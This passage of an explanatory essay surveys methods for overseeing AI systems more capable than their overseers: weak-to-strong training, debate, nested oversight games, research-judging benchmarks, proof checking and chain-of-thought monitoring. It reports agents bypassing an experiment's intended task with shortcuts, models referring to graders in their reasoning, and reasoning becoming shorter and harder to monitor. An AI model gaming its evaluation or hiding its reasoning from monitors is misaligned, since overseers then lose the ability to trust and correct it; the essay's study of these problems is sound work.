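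Whether a model learns to report the truth or to report what a person would think may depend on which is easier for it. Reporting the truth could be simpler, because the model would not also need to work out what a person would think. But a language model has already learned to predict what people write, including their mistakes, so pre-training may have given it most of what it needs to report what a person would think. This argument is about what training rewards, and it can't establish which habit a particular model has.

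If a verifier can settle a question, outcome training avoids the problem because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's belief. Developers could train a system on such questions and hope that it stays truthful on others. They would need evidence that it does, and they can't get that evidence by grading answers they can't judge.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Researchers can test part of this by replacing the human overseer with a weak model, because they know the correct answers even when the weak model doesn't. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a small model label training examples, sometimes wrongly, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The large model was usually more accurate than the small one. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, reached roughly GPT-3.5's level on language tasks when an additional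 training term encouraged it to stay confident where it disagreed with the labels. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot responses people prefer.

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the best possible score is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

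A student can outperform its teacher because it already has most of the relevant ability from pre-training, and the labels mainly indicate which task to do. This resembles the chess models that played better than the people they copied, since in both cases errors with no learnable pattern tend to average out. But Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's errors were for GPT-4. Human text contains many examples of people making the same mistakes, so a model trained on it might learn the mistakes along with the task.

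Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using AI agents to try to improve these methods. The teacher was a chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a base model with four billion. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five more days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

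Their methods worked less well on other kinds of tasks. The best one, developed on chat tasks, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming worse. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its commercial training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea at that scale, with a fairly simple way of scoring, so the failure may not reflect a fundamental limit.

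Some agents also found ways around the problem. On mathematics tasks, one ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer. On programming tasks, another ran the code to see whether it was correct. These are sensible ways to get right answers, but the purpose of the experiment was to learn how to supervise a model when no such shortcut exists. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

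The agents also had access to a server that returned the PGR of each idea. The overseers of a superhuman system would lack that score, because computing it requires correct answers. So the experiment shows that AI agents can search efficiently for a training method when someone else can measure success. It is weaker evidence that anybody could recognise a good method without the measurement. Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that models may eventually produce an "alien science" whose ideas people would find hard to verify.

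### Debate and the size of the gap

Goldman's layperson can learn something from watching experts answer each other's objections. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using such debates to oversee AI. Two models argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, who picks a winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that the judge could reach the right answer even when unable to find it alone.

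In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. After a debate, language model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88% of the time, compared with 48% and 60% without any help.

These are large gains, but the debaters' advantage was access to a text. They could quote passages, and a program verified the quotations, so a judge could settle some disputes without trusting either side. An advantage in ability is harder to overcome, because the judge may not understand the decisive point even after a debater makes it. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate helped weaker judges when only the debaters could see the relevant text, but the results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same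 information.

Scalable oversight covers methods by which people or weaker models supervise a more capable system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how this oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had models of different abilities play four oversight games and rated each model's general ability separately from its skill in each game. They found that skill in a game stays flat while a model is too weak to play it properly, then rises with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the task.

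They used these curves to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. With a gap of 400 rating points between the first overseer and the final system, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a game of hidden roles) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
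| Wargames | 9.4% |

For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9% of the available points. In two of the games, the overseer did little better than that. The overseer's chances fell further when the final system was stronger. These estimates come from curves fitted to models playing simplified games, so they are better evidence that oversight gets harder as the system gets stronger than of how likely a real overseer is to fail.

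Adding intermediate overseers helps only up to a point, because every overseer in the chain has to succeed. Suppose the rules of a game give the overseer in each contest an advantage worth 400 rating points. Against a system rated 400 points higher, the overseer wins half the time. One intermediate model splits this into two contests with gaps of 200 points. The overseer should win each contest 76% of the time, so the chance of winning both is 58%. With three intermediate models, the chance of winning each contest rises to 85%, but the chance of winning all four is only 52%.

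### Judging research before anyone has done it

Overseers could also ask AI systems to help them judge technical work, much as Goldman's layperson consults people who know how to appraise experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models are ready to do this for AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write research proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

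Even the experts often disagreed. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree with an initial preference only 53% of the time. After discussion, the estimate was 68% for preferences that the researcher felt strongly confident about. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated human agreement on these was 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Random guessing would do that well about 4% of the time, and Fable 5 was the best of many models, so the result is only weak evidence of skill. It agreed on 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. When proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

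Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging the 92 pairs, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the researchers discussed the proposals and could revise their scores. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, since nobody has carried out all the proposed projects to see which succeed. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose a point every time it was right and they were wrong. Today's models probably score low because their judgement is poor, given how badly agents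 have done at open-ended research. But as models improve, it will become harder to tell from this kind of test whether their judgement is worse or better than the experts'.

### Checking a proof without trusting its author

A verifier removes much of the need for trust. A proof checker lets anyone confirm, in seconds or hours, a claim that only experts could assess before, as an eclipse does for Goldman's layperson.

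The checker can have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the proof checker Lean, mentions a past soundness bug in Lean, meaning one that could let it accept a false proof. The post says that AI-generated Lean code can give strong evidence for a theorem, but only after people have run certain tests on it. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and in many cases nobody had yet run those tests systematically. The three papers that OpenAI later withdrew had no Lean code. This is slightly encouraging, but three papers chosen at random would all lack Lean code about 17% of the time.

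As with the Riemann hypothesis, people must also confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, because it may be true but too weak. Suppose an engineer wants a proof that a bridge can carry a lorry, but the formal statement is only that it can carry some vehicle. A valid proof that the bridge can carry a bicycle would prove that statement.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced its best-known result in physics, a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, and the pure version leaves out matter. Proving this is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross.

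In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statement in the Lean version matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They also checked that the formal argument corresponded to the written one. The committee had kept the proof secret, and mathematicians were pressing for its release. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the Lean version would come out first and the 1,147 written pages later.

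By November 25 the committee had finished checking the first submission. Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was a little too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the construction passed.

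Proof checking greatly reduced the committee's work, because five people could concentrate on the definitions and the statement instead of every step. But they needed great expertise to see that the statement was too weak. A layperson could have run the checker and seen the proof pass both before and after the committee's correction.

The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the construction relies on. A proof checker can't detect this, because a proof is equally valid whoever had the idea. Credit matters partly for fairness, and partly because someone who doesn't know how much of a construction came from published work can't tell how far the model went beyond it.

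The last statement released all the remaining material, with each item marked as unassessed. The committee still values a short delay for checking, but it doesn't think the group doing the checking should set the policy. Whatever the physicists decide, models can now produce proofs faster than experts can examine what the proofs are about.

Laboratory tests can verify claims about the world. Researchers found out which of GPT-6.2's protein designs bound to their targets without having to trust its reasoning. As with a formal statement, somebody has to choose what to test. An experiment that measures binding won't reveal that a protein is toxic, and a six-week trial won't reveal harm that takes ten years to appear. Laboratory tests are also slower and more expensive than proof checking, and some claims are too dangerous to test.

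### Reasoning that people can read

When no verifier is available, an overseer can still read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. This is useful because the reasoning is in ordinary language, which the model learned in pre-training by continuing explanations, worked solutions and arguments that people wrote for other people. Researchers could measure how often o3's reasoning referred to graders only because they could understand the words it was written in.

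A model's written reasoning is also testimony, and it may be incomplete or misleading. The written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. But if a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing, at least some of the necessary work has to appear in the text.

Outcome training weakens both advantages. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same reward whether the reasoning was clear, abbreviated or in a private code. If an odd use of a word happens to help, training will reinforce it. Pressure to use fewer tokens would encourage shorthand. The change may be small at first, since outcome training altered few word choices in one of the experiments on small models, but the reward includes no incentive to keep the language readable.

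If developers rewarded clear reasoning directly, they would be training the model on human judgements of how its reasoning looks. That would bring back the problem of the vault, because reasoning that people find convincing may not be the reasoning that produced the answer.

Models can also get better at tasks they do without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that OpenAI's Astra scored at least 98% on ten of 37 benchmarks when it wasn't allowed to reason in writing, whereas GPT-5.5 had reached that level on four. ptd (2026), in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 as saying that the newer version of Astra is substantially better than its predecessor at difficult tasks without visible reasoning. According to the same passages, the GPT-6.2 models generally used fewer reasoning tokens than earlier models and were harder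 to monitor.

The decline isn't uniform. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, GPT-6.2 Astra's was generally more informative than its predecessor's, but GPT-6.2 Sol's was less informative. Astra's reasoning therefore seems to have become less useful partly because it was shorter. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of outcome training, because the models also differ in size, design and training text.

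Unfamiliar notation isn't necessarily a bad sign. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when Astra played unfamiliar games, it wrote their mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand to track them. Mathematicians do much the same, and readers can learn their notation. Whether people could learn a model's notation depends on how regular it is and whether it stays the same across tasks.

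### Learning from AlphaZero

Overseers can also try to learn what the system knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero had learned and people had not. AlphaZero is a hard case because it trained without human games and produces no written explanations. The researchers searched its network for patterns of internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from inferior ones. They kept those that seemed absent from human play and that another network could learn from examples.

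Schut and colleagues then gave four top grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these concepts. The players first tried to solve some on their own, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that people don't yet have but can grasp.

Only four grandmasters took part, so it is hard to separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of practice. The researchers also counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the grandmasters were learning to agree with AlphaZero. That is a reasonable standard in chess, because AlphaZero's results show that its moves win games. If a system gave advice on economic policy, people could learn to agree with it without finding out whether the advice was right.

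Unlike the other methods, however, the study narrows the gap by teaching the human judge some of what the system knows. A grandmaster who understands why a move works no longer has to rely on AlphaZero's choice, and can judge similar moves alone. Transferring a few ideas about a board game took world-class players and a specially developed method, so overseers would have to choose carefully which parts of a system's knowledge to learn.
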